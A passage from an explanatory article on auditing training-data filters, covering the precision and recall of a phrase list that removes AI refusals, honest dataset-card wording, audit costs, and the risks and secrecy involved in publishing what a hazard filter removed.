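| Unannounced safe substitute | 4 | 8 | 30 | 388 | 7% |
| **All** | 240 | 20 | 1,800 | 970 | 65% |

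The recall estimates for subtypes are rough because each depends on ten or fewer misses. But the difference between 94% and 20% is too large to be sampling error, and is expected from a phrase list.

The audit would also describe the 160 wrong flags in the sample. Suppose that 60 were letters or emails containing an apology, 68 were full answers that opened with a disclaimer, and 32 were something else. At that rate, the filter deleted about 1,200 good answers in total, including 450 letters and emails. That explains most of the change in composition. An easy fix would be to exempt requests for letters from the search.

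The audit supports this description for a dataset card: "A phrase list removed 3,000 rows, about 60% of them refusals; about 970 refusals remain, mostly without stock phrases." The words "refusals removed" would be wrong, because some refusals remain and about 1,200 of the removed rows were not refusals. A reader who wants a model that never refuses would learn from the full description that the dataset needs more work. Refusals fell from about 2.8% of the original dataset to 1.0% of the filtered one.

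### Cost, danger and secrecy

At 30 seconds a row, labelling the example would take each coder 20 hours, which is reasonable for a dataset that many people will use but a lot for a hobbyist. One coder could do a smaller audit of 200 removed rows and 300 retained ones in about four hours. This would measure precision to within about seven percentage points. The coder would probably find about three missed refusals, which would put recall between 39% and 84%. That range is too wide for comparing filters, but a single missed refusal is enough to disprove the claim "refusals removed". A builder with only an hour could read 100 removed rows, report the precision and state that recall is unknown.

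For pretraining data, this can take much more work because pages are long and the target may be very rare. Builders can reduce the work as Reflection did, by sampling more heavily where the target is likely and weighting the results.

Publishing the text that a weapons filter removed could help someone find dangerous material. Publishing hashes instead hides the text, but if the original pages came from a public crawl, anyone could hash the whole crawl, look for matches and obtain a list of hazardous pages. When both the crawl and the filtered corpus are public, people can already find these pages by comparing the two, so hashes add little risk. When the filtered corpus is private, the builder should keep the hashes private too.

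A builder can still publish the definition, the counts and the error rates. Examples of harmless pages that the filter removed by mistake are also safe to publish, and they are often the most informative part of an audit. Maini and colleagues printed several mistakes by models they had tried as safety scorers. One model gave a page about motorised sunglasses a score of 4 for "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". A vetted outside auditor could label a random sample of the hazardous rows and publish only the totals. Friedrich and colleagues limited access to their models, images and annotations to research use, and this restriction may be enough for less dangerous material. A phrase list for refusals can be published, since phrases such as "I cannot assist" are harmless.

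AI companies regard how they select and treat training data as core intellectual capital, and fear that detailed disclosures would let competitors infer how they train their models, according to a Goodwin analysis reported by PYMNTS. This is a fair reason to keep a phrase list, a classifier or the removed rows private, but precision and recall reveal very little about how a filter works. Reflection published error rates for its page filters and the number of tokens left after each stage of web filtering, while keeping its web-page parser proprietary.

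A company with secrets to protect could publish its definition of the target, the share of rows removed, and the filter's precision and recall, with the sample sizes used to estimate them. Outsiders could not check those numbers, so an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement should repeat the labelling on a small sample. A company that refuses even this can still write "we removed rows that matched a list of phrases" instead of "refusals removed", which takes no extra work and reveals no secrets.
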